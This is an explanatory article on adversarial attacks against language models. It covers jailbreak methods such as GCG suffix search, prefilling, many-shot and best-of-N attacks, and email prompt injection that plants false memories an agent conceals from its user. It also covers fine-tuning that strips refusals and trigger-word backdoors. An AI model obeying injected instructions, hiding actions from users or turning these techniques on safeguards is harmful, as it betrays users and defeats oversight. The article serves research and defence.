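# Adversarial prompts, poisoned training data and the lack of behavioural guarantees for language models

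## How a language model acquires its behaviour, and where an attacker can reach it

A language model is a computer program that estimates how a given text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that further training has turned into assistants, and many companies now connect the same models to tools such as a web browser, a mailbox or a command line. Developers train these assistants to refuse certain requests, for example for help in building a weapon. Someone who wants the harmful behaviour anyway can manipulate either the prompt, which is the text the model receives while in use, or the training data, long before anyone uses the model. Researchers call the study of both adversarial machine learning. The field is older than chatbots, and its early targets were spam filters, malware detectors and image classifiers.

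### Tokens, weights and activations

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short chunks of characters: a common word is usually one token, a rare word several. For every token in a fixed vocabulary (tens of thousands of them, or more) the model computes the probability that this token comes next, given all the text so far. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts nearly all the probability on "Paris". Ordinary software around the model then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. An answer of n tokens y₁, …, yₙ to a prompt x therefore has the probability

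p(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

So the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, and an answer that the developers dislike is usually improbable rather than impossible. (The standard last step of the computation gives every token a probability above zero. Some software discards the least likely tokens before drawing, which does rule out some continuations, though without any regard to whether they are harmful.)

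The model computes the probabilities for the next token through a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers in this calculation that are set during training, and a large model has many billions of them. They stay fixed while people use the model, so everyone who uses a given model shares the same weights. The activations are the intermediate results, which the model computes anew for each prompt.

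A training program sets the model's weights, rather than a programmer choosing them. The program runs the model on a piece of text, finds the probability p that the model gave the actual next token, and calculates a penalty of −log p, which is about 0.7 if p was 0.5 and about 4.6 if it was 0.01. It then uses calculus to compute the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the penalty, and moves every weight slightly in that direction. It repeats this an enormous number of times.

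### What each stage of training adds

The training stages differ in the text they use and in what they penalise. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), illustrates them with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

Pretraining is the first stage and by far the largest. The model learns to predict text drawn mostly from the public web, whose average quality is low. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens to make the best use of computing power, and developers scrape the web because they need text on that scale. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. It may answer a question or add more questions, since web pages do both. It has also learned much that its developers do not want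 it to repeat.

The training that follows pretraining is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model continues next-token training on a small set of sample conversations in which people wrote the answers a good assistant should give. (Fine-tuning in general means any later training of a pretrained model on a smaller, chosen dataset.) For preference training, people compare two or more answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. In reinforcement learning, the language model then writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes the high-scoring answers more probable. Developers now also use reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as writing code that has to pass tests.

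Refusal comes out of post-training. The model contains no line of code that compares a request with a list and stops. Trainers supplied examples in which the right answer to a dangerous request was to decline, and they scored refusals highly, until the opening words of a refusal became the likely continuation after requests like those. Nobody specified what counts as "like those"; that depends on what the network happened to pick up from the examples. Nor does this training necessarily delete what the model learned earlier. Among the known attacks, Vassilev and colleagues list further fine-tuning that takes the refusals out again, which could not work if refusal were a rule stored somewhere outside the weights. (Companies do put separate filters around their models. Some of these are plain rules, but many are trained classifiers, and refusal by a classifier is a learned tendency too.)

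Current models decline plainly worded harmful requests far more often than the models of a few years ago. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution against reading much into this in *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, a survey of 116 attacks and 63 defences. In their experiments on two small open models, good behaviour on plain requests did not imply resistance to requests engineered to get through. These results are thin evidence about the largest commercial systems, but for a model of any size, behaviour on ordinary requests and behaviour on requests built to defeat it have to be measured separately.

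### Who can write to which part

Each stage takes in text from somebody, and so does the finished model every time it runs.

| Part of the pipeline | Who can write to it | What an attacker can do there |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Anyone who publishes on the public web | Data poisoning |
| Sample answers and preference comparisons | Data contractors and other people whom the developer asks for examples or ratings | Data poisoning |
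| Later fine-tuning | Customers of a fine-tuning service; anyone who downloads published weights | Data poisoning; removal of refusals |
| The user's part of the prompt | Users | Jailbreaks |
| Web pages, emails, documents and tool results that the model reads | Whoever wrote them | Prompt injection |

The public web gives attackers their widest access to training data. Publishers of training sets may distribute a list of web addresses instead of the texts. Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and put new content there before the next developer downloads from them.

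An adversarial prompt is an input that someone wrote or optimised to make a trained model do what its developers trained it not to do. If the user supplies it, in order to get the model to comply with a request it should refuse, it is a jailbreak. In prompt injection the user is the victim: a third party places instructions in text that the model reads, and these turn the model against the person it is working for. Suppose somebody asks an assistant to summarise the morning's email, and one message contains a sentence, addressed to the assistant, about forwarding the rest of the mailbox to a stranger. The user's request and the stranger's sentence reach the model as one run of tokens. Vassilev and colleagues trace many weaknesses of language-model applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions, and they compare it to SQL injection, the decades-old trick of slipping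 database commands into a web form. (Their usage is slightly wider. They call the email case indirect prompt injection, and also speak of a direct kind, in which the user overrides the instructions of whoever built the application.)

Models that act as agents, using tools to carry out tasks over many steps, have more such openings. Mia and colleagues count memory, tool outputs and messages from other agents among them. A note planted in an agent's memory can stay there until a later session retrieves it. The agent's final answer may look harmless even though one of its earlier actions was harmful.

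Data poisoning means planting examples in training data to change how the trained model behaves. The change may affect all inputs or only one subject. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a word, a string, a date or some other feature. Backdoors are hard to notice because the model behaves normally without the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues point out that, for classifiers, backdoors are the only attacks that require control over both the training data and the later input. With language models, the attacker doesn't always need to control the input, because a trigger such as a date can appear there without the attacker's involvement.

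Attackers also differ in what they can see. An attacker with white-box access has full knowledge of the system, including its weights. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see the outputs, and grey-box access covers the range between. White-box attacks are realistic against models whose developers publish the weights. They may seem unrealistic against a company that guards its weights, but researchers often run them to learn how bad the worst case is.

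The usual score for all of these attacks is the attack success rate, which is the share of either attempts or test prompts on which the attacker succeeds. The two versions can give very different results. If an attacker tries each of 100 harmful prompts ten times and succeeds exactly once with each, the rate is 10% by attempts and 100% by prompts.

### Earlier work on classifiers

Both routes were familiar before language models became widespread. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked programs that detect malware in PDF files. Such a detector computes a score g(x) for a file x and flags the file unless the score is below zero. The attacker starts from a malicious file x⁰ and uses gradient descent to search for the x with the lowest score within a set distance of x⁰. Neural networks are also trained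 by gradient descent, but here the weights stay fixed and the input changes. Biggio and colleagues also considered an attacker who has never seen the trained detector. She collects her own files, gets labels for them from the detector if she can, trains a substitute on those labels, and attacks the substitute. They concluded that detectors of this kind are easy to evade.

In the same year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) did something similar to image classifiers in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and coined the term "adversarial examples". For an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r that makes the network label x + r as l. They found a barely visible change for every image they tried, on every network. In one set of examples, the network labelled all the altered pictures as ostriches. On handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1,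 changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise about sixteen times as strong left the digits hardly readable to a person, but the classifier still got 51% of them right, so a test using only random noise would have missed the weakness.

The altered images also fooled other networks. Depending on the pair of networks, between 2% and 87% of the digits altered to fool one also fooled the other. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributed the weakness to the largely linear way in which networks add up their inputs. Tiny changes to thousands of pixels make a large sum when they all push in the same direction. This explanation did not settle the question, and mathematical work on it continues, for instance in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

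Poisoning goes back at least to attacks on worm detection in 2006 and on spam filters in 2008, according to Vassilev and colleagues. Most of the early work aimed to make a classifier worse in general. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) aimed for a face-recognition system that works normally except when the attacker appears. Their attacker knows neither the model nor the rest of the training data, and can only add a few labelled pictures. Five poisoned images among roughly 600,000 were enough to make the system identify inputs resembling one chosen picture as the person the attacker wanted to impersonate. About fifty were enough to make a reusable pattern work as a trigger, with an attack success rate (here the share of images with the trigger that received the attacker's chosen label) above 90%. The trigger could even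 be a physical object, such as a particular pair of reading glasses. Fifty images are less than 0.01% of the data, whereas earlier attacks had often assumed about 20%. Later experiments measured how many planted documents it takes to poison a language model.

### Four strengths of assurance

People can mean several things when they say a language model has been checked and is safe, and much of the disagreement about these models depends on which meaning they have in mind.

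A passed test is the weakest form of assurance about behaviour. A learner who passes a driving test has driven one route on one day without serious mistakes. That is some evidence of how they drive, but not direct evidence of how they would handle black ice.

A statistical bound is a limit on how often failures occur when cases are drawn in a particular way. If a factory picks 300 light bulbs at random from a large batch and all of them work, it can state with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of the batch are faulty. The bound doesn't apply if someone who knows which bulbs are faulty chooses the bulb, as an attacker does with a model's inputs.

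A certificate is a mathematical proof that a system's output stays correct under a stated, bounded change to its input or its training data. The last digit of a book's ISBN offers a similar guarantee, because simple arithmetic proves that it will catch any single mistyped digit. The proof doesn't cover two wrong digits, because their errors can cancel.

The strongest kind of guarantee is a proof that covers all inputs. For example, we can be sure without surveying anyone that in any group of 367 people, at least two share a birthday, because there are only 366 possible dates.

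Only proofs of these last two kinds provide a behavioural guarantee, which here means a justified claim that a model will not show a given behaviour on any input in a stated set. According to Vassilev and colleagues, current practice is far from that. Widely used machine-learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that exist for parts of cryptography, and most defences are used because they appear to work. Formal verification, which avionics relies on at great expense, does not yet scale to large models.

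The case for looking inside the model starts from the two routes by which attackers can reach its behaviour, the prompt and the training data. More training makes bad behaviour rarer on inputs like those in the training set, but it may not change behaviour on other inputs or remove a planted trigger. Testing covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try. If neither blocks both routes, and proofs are infeasible for models of this size, an attack that can't be seen in the text might still be detectable in the activations and weights. Some researchers have therefore built defences that read or change them. Every step of this argument is open to challenge, especially the last, because a detector that reads activations is usually a trained classifier too, and an attacker can try to fool it.

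## Adversarial prompts: why they work and how they are found

Because models learn refusal from examples, an attacker can look for wording that still conveys the harmful request but doesn't trigger a refusal. Users have shared such wording on social media since the release of ChatGPT, and researchers have found some of the reasons it works and ways to search for it automatically.

### Two gaps in safety training

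In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why adversarial prompts work and tested them on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, both new at the time.

The researchers called the first cause competing objectives. Training rewards a chatbot for continuing text plausibly, following instructions and refusing harmful requests, and a prompt can set these goals against each other. In one attack, the user tells the model to begin its answer with a particular cheerful sentence of agreement. The instruction is harmless in itself, but a refusal would be a very odd continuation of that sentence. GPT-4 complied with 22% of 32 harmful prompts under this attack. When the researchers replaced the cheerful sentence with a plain greeting, the rate fell to 6%, compared with 3% when there was no attack. Another attack set rules that forbade the words usually used in refusals. It worked on 25%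 of the prompts, and on none of them when the rules encouraged apologies instead.

The second cause is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can often handle requests in forms it was never shown how to refuse. Wei and colleagues wrote the harmful prompts in Base64, which encodes data as letters and digits, and asked for the answers in Base64 too. GPT-4 complied with 34% and Claude v1.3 with 38%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is smaller and less capable, complied with only 3%, mostly because it couldn't decode the text; 91% of its replies were unclear.

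Combining the tricks made them much more effective. One combination worked on 94% of the original 32 prompts with GPT-4 and 81% with Claude. On another 317 prompts, which the researchers hadn't looked at while designing it, it worked on 93% with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude. For each of the original prompts, at least one of 28 attacks worked on each model. Claude's developer, Anthropic, had apparently trained it to refuse harmful role play. The most successful role-play jailbreak then in circulation worked on 75% of the original prompts with GPT-4 and none with Claude, so the training had blocked that kind of attack but not others.

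Wei and colleagues argue that larger models won't solve either problem. The reinforcement learning used to train InstructGPT includes terms that keep the model close to its pretrained state, so the conflict between objectives is part of the training. As models gain abilities, safety training has to cover more forms of input. A separate filter that is weaker than the model it guards has the same problem, since it can't flag an encoded request that it can't decode.

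The evidence for these two causes is suggestive rather than conclusive. Wei and colleagues had no access to the weights or training data of either model, and they describe their confirmation as indirect. Both causes are also broad enough to fit almost any jailbreak after the fact. The comparisons that changed a single ingredient are better evidence, but they rest on 32 prompts, so 22% against 6% means seven prompts against two. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treated the two causes as a hypothesis. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tested the second cause further by combining techniques that a model resists individually, because safety training may cover each technique but not the combination.

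### The first few tokens of the answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, and found that 96.1% of its answers began with one of two stock phrases of refusal or apology. They then inserted a phrase of this kind at the start of answers from the corresponding base model, which has had no refusal training. This reduced the base model's rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase, probably because refusals are fairly common in ordinary text and are seldom followed by help.

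So safety training could score well by changing little more than the opening of the answer, and that seems to be largely what happened. Qi and colleagues compared the probabilities that the chatbot and its base model gave to each token of a harmful answer. The two models differed strongly over the first few tokens and much less after that. The probability of a harmful answer h₁, …, hₙ to a request x splits into two factors:

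p(h₁, …, hₙ | x) = p(h₁ | x) × p(h₂, …, hₙ | x, h₁).

Training can push the first factor close to zero while the second stays close to one. The harmful answer is then very unlikely overall, but nearly certain once its first token is in place.

Ordinary post-training doesn't correct this. People who write sample answers don't write ones that start to explain how to build a bomb and then refuse. Reinforcement learning only scores answers the model produces, and a model that almost always opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening that would lose points.

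An attacker who can write the start of the answer can skip the refusal. This is easy with an open model, and some companies have offered it as a feature. Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully for 42.1% of the instructions when given the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, and for 57.0% when given the first 40. The same account helps explain why repeated sampling works, since some samples will happen not to start with a refusal.

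Qi and colleagues then tested their explanation by changing the depth of the training. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 artificial examples, mixed with ordinary instructions to preserve the model's other behaviour. Half of the examples began a harmful answer and switched to a refusal within the first 100 tokens. With the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer already in place, the success rate fell from 57.0% to 4.5% of instructions. An attack that varies the settings for drawing tokens fell from 54.9% to 11.3%, but Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an automated search for adversarial prompts, fell only from 36.5% to 18.4%. Shallow training was therefore a cause of these failures, but it can't be the only one. All three attacks predate the extra training, and an attack designed to get around it might do better.

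*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reached a similar result with preference training in stages. Its measure of how strongly training suppresses harmful text between tokens 20 and 100 of the answer rose from 3.3 to 9.0, averaged over three models, and the models resisted prefilled answers better. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's activations still distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones deep into the text, and more clearly as the answer goes on, at least at the special tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn. The model evidently computes something related to harm even while it continues the harmful answer, which is one reason researchers are interested in defences that read activations.

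### Finding a prompt by search

If refusal depends so much on the opening of the answer, an attacker can search for whatever input makes a compliant opening likely. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, turned this into an optimisation problem. They keep the harmful request x and add a suffix s of 20 tokens, which need not mean anything to a person. They also choose a target y*, which is the opening of an answer that agrees and restates the request. The search then minimises the loss

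L(s) = −log p(y* | x, s).

This is the penalty from pretraining, used to adjust the suffix instead of the weights. A complete harmful answer would be too specific a target, since many other answers would serve the attacker equally well. But a single word of agreement would be too easy, because a suffix could produce it by changing the subject to something harmless.

Text is harder to search than images. A program can make a pixel slightly brighter, but it can't move a token slightly towards another token. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 640,000 ways to change one token of the suffix, which is far too many to try at every step. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, uses the gradient to decide which ones are worth trying:

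1. For each of the 20 positions, the program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the choice of token there. This gives a rough estimate of the effect of every possible replacement, and the program keeps the 256 most promising.
2. It draws 512 replacements at random from these lists, each of which changes one position.
3. It runs the model on all 512 altered suffixes and computes the actual loss for each.
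4. It keeps the suffix with the lowest loss and returns to the first step.

Zou and colleagues ran this search for 500 steps, or 500 × 512 = 256,000 evaluations, a tiny fraction of the 32,000²⁰ possible suffixes. They optimised one suffix on 25 harmful requests at once, then tested it on 100 new ones. Llama-2-7B-Chat made a reasonable attempt at 84% of the new requests, and Vicuna-7B, another open chatbot, at 98%.

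An earlier method called AutoPrompt is nearly identical to GCG, but it picks one position in advance and tries replacements only there. In a harder test, where Llama-2-7B-Chat had to output an exact harmful string, AutoPrompt succeeded on 3% of the strings and GCG on 57% with the same number of evaluations. Other researchers had previously reported that automatic search could not reliably break such models. A small improvement in the search exposed a weakness that was already there, so failing to find an adversarial prompt is weak evidence that none exists.

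GCG needs the model's weights, but the suffixes it finds often work on models whose weights are secret, just as images altered to fool one classifier often fool others. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on small open models, then tested four of them on commercial models with 388 harmful requests. With at least one of the four suffixes, GPT-3.5 complied with 86.6% of the requests, Google's PaLM-2 with 66.0% and GPT-4 with 46.9% (elsewhere the paper gives 53.6% for GPT-4). Without a suffix, GPT-3.5 complied with 1.8% and GPT-4 with 8.0%. One possible reason for the high rates on OpenAI's models is that Vicuna, one of the open models, was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. Beyond a certain point, longer searches produced suffixes that fitted the open models more closely but worked less well on others.

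An attacker without access to the target's weights can also use another language model to search for prompts. Mia and colleagues describe two well-known methods. In PAIR, an attacking model writes a prompt and revises it based on the target's reply. TAP develops several lines of revision as a tree and prunes the unpromising branches. Both produce readable text, whereas a GCG suffix usually looks like gibberish, but they may need many queries and they depend on how good the attacking model is. Reinforcement learning can move this work to an earlier stage. The attacker trains a model to write adversarial prompts by rewarding it whenever a prompt works on a practice target, and the trained model can then produce a new prompt in a single pass.

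People are still surprisingly good at finding adversarial prompts by hand. One of Zou's co-authors took the requests for which the suffixes had failed on GPT-3.5, spent at most 30 seconds rewording each, and got nearly all of them through. Most attackers wouldn't need even that much skill, since they can choose from known jailbreaks. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) automated the choice with bandit algorithms, which learn from earlier results what to try next. Even after the researchers removed the 60 best jailbreaks and left only the 10 worst, three of these algorithms succeeded about 50% of the time, averaged over 15 models, compared with about 20% when choosing without learning.

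### What length and repetition add

Some attacks need hardly any search and rely on many examples instead. In many-shot jailbreaking, the prompt contains a long invented conversation in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another, followed by the attacker's real question. Anil, Durmus and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's Claude 2.0 in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*. On the tasks they tested, it never worked with 5 invented exchanges and worked consistently with 256. The invented answers don't have to be about the same subject as the real question. Examples from several other kinds of harm were enough to get deceptive content, though examples of discrimination alone were not.

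The effect grows in a regular way. If n is the number of invented exchanges, then on average

−log P(harmful answer | n exchanges) = C·n^(−α) + K,

where C, α and K are constants fitted to the data. This is a power law. To see how it behaves, take K = 0 and α = 0.5, and suppose that 16 exchanges give the harmful answer a probability of 1%. Quadrupling the number of exchanges halves the negative logarithm, so 64 exchanges give 10% and 256 give about 32%.

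Safety training made the harmful answer less likely when the prompt contained no examples, but it did not reduce the exponent α. With the numbers above, training that doubled C would only force the attacker to use four times as many exchanges. Schaeffer, one of the co-authors, likewise says that training against the attack itself only raised the number of exchanges needed. Modifying the prompt before it reached the model worked better, and in one case reduced the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%.

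Anil and colleagues found similar power laws when models learned harmless tasks from examples in the prompt. They suspect that one mechanism is behind both, which would make it hard to remove the weakness without also removing a useful ability. In their tests, larger models learned faster from examples and were more vulnerable. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found the same power law in the newer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Ordinary chat windows don't let users insert invented turns, so the basic version of the attack needs the programming interface.

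An attacker can also just try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

For p = 0.1% and k = 1,000, this is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. After 5,000 attempts it exceeds 99%. A developer who tests the same request 100 times has only about a 10% chance of seeing the failure.

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, measured how often repeated attempts get a model to answer harmful requests. Their program makes random changes to a request, such as scrambled letters and odd capitals, and sends new versions until one gets a harmful answer. They tested 159 harmful requests and counted a request as broken if any version worked. With up to 10,000 versions of each request, they broke 89% on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were leading models in 2024. On Claude, 100 versions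 were enough to break 41%, while asking once in plain words broke 0.6%. With 500 attempts on GPT-4o, random changes broke about 22 times as many requests as repeating the original wording did. But the successful versions did not work reliably, producing a harmful answer only about 20% of the time when the researchers sent them again.

Hughes and colleagues fitted another power law to the share of requests broken (ASR), −log(ASR) = a·N^(−b), where N is the number of versions. For text, they could predict the ASR at 10,000 versions from only the first 1,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

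This is puzzling, because the formula for independent attempts implies much faster progress than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found that differences between requests explain the slower progress. Each request follows 1 − (1 − p)^k, but p varies enormously from one to the next. Suppose half of the requests have p = 2% and the other half p = 0.002%. The average is about 1%, and if every request had that probability, 1,000 attempts would break practically all of them. With the split, they would break nearly all of the first half and about 2% of the second, so about 51% overall. The easy requests are soon broken, and further progress depends on the hard ones. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the share broken follows a power law with exponent b when the density of requests with success probability p behaves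 like p^(b−1) near zero, and, under mild conditions, only then. Llama 3 8B is the exception, and this account explains why. The attack broke every request on it within the budget, so there was no tail of very hard requests, and progress was faster than any power law.

The power law is now in dispute. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that some harmful requests succeeded on nearly every attempt, while a large share never succeeded in 100 attempts, and that the smooth distribution used in earlier forecasts did not fit this pattern. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the success rate follows a clean power law, and suggests that the faster growth reported at large N may only reflect the limited size of the datasets. Forecasts far beyond the tested number of attempts are therefore risky. For example, 100 failed attempts can't show whether a request will never succeed this way or has a 3%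 chance of succeeding on each attempt. Outside the laboratory, attempts are also not independent, because an attacker learns from each failure and a company may notice and block an account that sends thousands of garbled messages.

### Instructions hidden in what a model reads

Prompt injection exploits a different weakness, which is that it is hard to tell who is making a request from a single sequence of tokens. Forwarding an email or saving a note is proper if the user asks for it, so training a model to refuse harmful topics does not teach it to refuse the same request from someone else. Developers mark the different parts of the sequence with special tokens, but a model learns only through training to treat these marks as significant. In the many-shot experiments, Anil and colleagues replaced the usual user and assistant labels with others and found that the activations for the new labels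 came to resemble those for the real ones over the course of the prompt.

*Not what you've signed up for* (2023) demonstrated such attacks on a search application built on GPT-4. In one test, instructions placed in the middle of a full Wikipedia article led the application to search for a phrase that brought up a second set of instructions. Another injection, written as Base64 text for the model to decode, also worked.

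Adversarial prompts can do more harm when an assistant keeps notes between conversations. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied agents that read their user's email and remember the user's preferences and affairs. The attacker knows the user's address and can send one email, but receives no feedback and doesn't know which language model the agent runs on. The attack succeeds only if the agent saves a false memory, its visible reply doesn't reveal this, and the memory changes its behaviour in a later conversation. The Hacker News reports that in one test case, the false memory was that the user's daily limit for sending money had gone up to $10,000.

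Zhang and colleagues trained a language model, MemGhost, to write these emails. They built an imitation agent to practise on, and a second language model scored the outcome. The reward was

R = R_memory × (R_silence + λ).

R_memory is zero if the agent saves nothing, and much smaller if the note is saved in a file that the agent consults only occasionally. R_silence is high if the reply reveals nothing about the saved note. The small constant λ ensures that an email that gets the memory saved still gets some reward early in training, when the agent tends to announce what it has done. MemGhost was trained first on emails that another model had found by repeated revision, and then by reinforcement learning against imitation agents with varying language models, instructions and tasks. It could then write an email for a new false memory in one pass.

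Of 56 test cases that it had not seen in training, MemGhost succeeded in 49 (87.5%) against OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on GPT-5.4, and in 40 (71.4%) against an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code SDK and running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The Hacker News reports that an input filter missed more than 90% of the emails, and that a model hardened against instructions in email still followed them about half the time.

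The test conditions favoured the attacker in several ways. The agents were checking mail in the background, where they often send the user no message, and success was generally lower when a user was present. The emails were already in an isolated test inbox, so they didn't have to get past a spam filter. Zhang and colleagues also began with 200 false memories, placed each one directly into the memory of OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and kept only the 108 that changed its behaviour. This selection is reasonable for studying how a false memory gets in, but it means that 87.5% is not the success rate for an arbitrary one. OpenClaw's developers objected that they advise users to let a separate agent without memory or tools read untrusted email and pass on a summary. The study did not test that set-up.

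Zhang later told The Hacker News that his team had sent the emails from an ordinary Gmail account to another account it controlled. Gmail filtered out some variants, but in more than half the cases the agent still saved the false memory without telling the user. The team has not yet published this experiment, and the figure covers only the first two of the three conditions for success.

### How much harder recent models are to break

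Many of the success rates above belong to models that developers replaced long ago, and there is good evidence of progress since. It was visible early on: the suffixes that broke 47.9% of requests on Anthropic's Claude 1 broke only 2.1% on Claude 2. In the MemGhost study, a blunt instruction to save a note and keep quiet about it failed almost every time against the strongest models. OpenClaw's developers also point to a public challenge in which participants sent thousands of emails to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, and none of them extracted the secret it was holding. (The challenge concerned theft of data, so it doesn't show how the same model would respond to false memories, and Zhang and colleagues left Opus 4.6 out because of its cost.)

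However, resistance to one attack is a poor predictor of resistance to another. Claude 2 withstood nearly all of the transferred suffixes but failed against 256 invented exchanges. GPT-5.4 ignored the crude injections but followed most of those that MemGhost had learned to write. A re-test of twelve published defences with adaptive attacks showed the same pattern on a larger scale. The effort an attack takes is therefore a more informative measure than whether a model resists a fixed list of prompts. Models have improved by that measure, because casual attempts that worked in 2023 now mostly fail. But an attacker who can train a model offline makes most of the effort once, and can then generate as many new emails as he likes.

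## Corrupted fine-tuning data: how a few examples change a trained model

An adversarial prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the attacker has to deliver it each time. An attacker who can slip examples into a later round of training changes the weights. One way to do this is through a fine-tuning service, where a company trains a copy of its model on sample conversations that a customer uploads.

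Corrupted fine-tuning data can damage a model in three ways. The model may stop refusing harmful requests in general. It may acquire a backdoor and behave normally until the trigger appears. Training on one narrow subject may also change how the model behaves on subjects the data didn't cover.

### Why a few examples can be enough

Fine-tuning starts from the trained weights θ and looks for a change Δθ that minimises

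Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ).

Here uᵢ is the user's message in example i, aᵢ is the answer to imitate, and sᵢ is the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before the conversation. The penalty is the same as in pretraining, except that it counts only the tokens of the answer.

The gradient of the penalty is largest when the model gives the wanted token a low probability. The last step of the network turns a raw score for each token into a probability, and the gradient of the penalty with respect to the wanted token's score is p − 1, where p is that token's probability. The gradient has a size of 0.999 when the probability is 0.1%, but only 0.01 when it is 99%. With shallow refusal training, mainly the opening of a harmful answer is improbable, so fine-tuning on such answers acts largely on the few tokens that the refusal depends on.

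The model also uses the same weights for every request, so an update that makes a compliant opening more likely after ten dangerous requests will tend to do the same after other requests that the network processes similarly. If none of the new examples contains a refusal, no term in the sum above penalises the model if it stops refusing. This makes the experimental results less surprising, though it doesn't prove that ten examples are enough.

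### Losing refusals in general

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's paid service and Llama-2-7B-Chat on their own machines. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions that were not in the training data, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. The table shows the share of answers graded 5.

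| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful requests with harmful answers | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful requests with harmful answers | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples of an obedient character | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

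Training on the ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 with OpenAI's service, and for Llama it took five weight updates. By comparison, refusal training had used thousands or even millions of examples.

The ten examples in the third row contained nothing harmful. In some, the assistant described itself as a completely obedient agent, and in others it carried out innocent tasks, always beginning with the same sentence of agreement. When the researchers gave the original models the same system prompt, neither produced any answers with the worst grade. The training therefore made the difference, and it mostly taught the models how to begin an answer.

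Fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly, two popular collections of ordinary instructions and answers used to make models more helpful, also weakened the models' safety. Qi and colleagues suggest that the models may forget some of their safety training, or that training for helpfulness pulls against it. The damage was smaller than with the hostile data, and it grew when the researchers used higher learning rates and smaller batches than the official recipe for Llama recommends, so a careful trainer can limit it. But even a company that only adapts a model to customer service can't assume that it will still refuse harmful requests afterwards.

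A reviewer could have caught every explicitly harmful example by reading the data, but OpenAI's automatic filters missed most of them. Its public moderation tool flagged only 17 of the 100 harmful requests and 21 of the answers, and the checks built into the fine-tuning service stopped none of them, though GPT-4 gave all 100 the worst grade. Even GPT-4 flagged none of the examples with the obedient character, and the Alpaca data contains nothing to flag. Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about the results before publishing, so its checks may have improved since.

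Adding refusals to the training data helped more. Mixing 100 refusals into the 100 harmful examples lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%. Adding 1,000 refusals to the Alpaca dataset lowered it from 31.8% to 22.1%. No mixture brought the rate back to its level before fine-tuning.

### Backdoors in sample answers

A simple test with harmful requests would reveal that a customer's model has lost its refusals, but Qi and colleagues showed how to get around such a test. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful requests with three words appended, each paired with a harmful answer, and 100 harmful requests without those words, each paired with a refusal. The resulting model gave answers with the most harmful grade to 4.2% of test instructions without the three words, not much above the original model's 1.8%. With the three words appended, the rate was 63.3%.

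The refusals train the model to tie the harmful behaviour to the trigger. Without them, a model that complied with every request would fit the data equally well.

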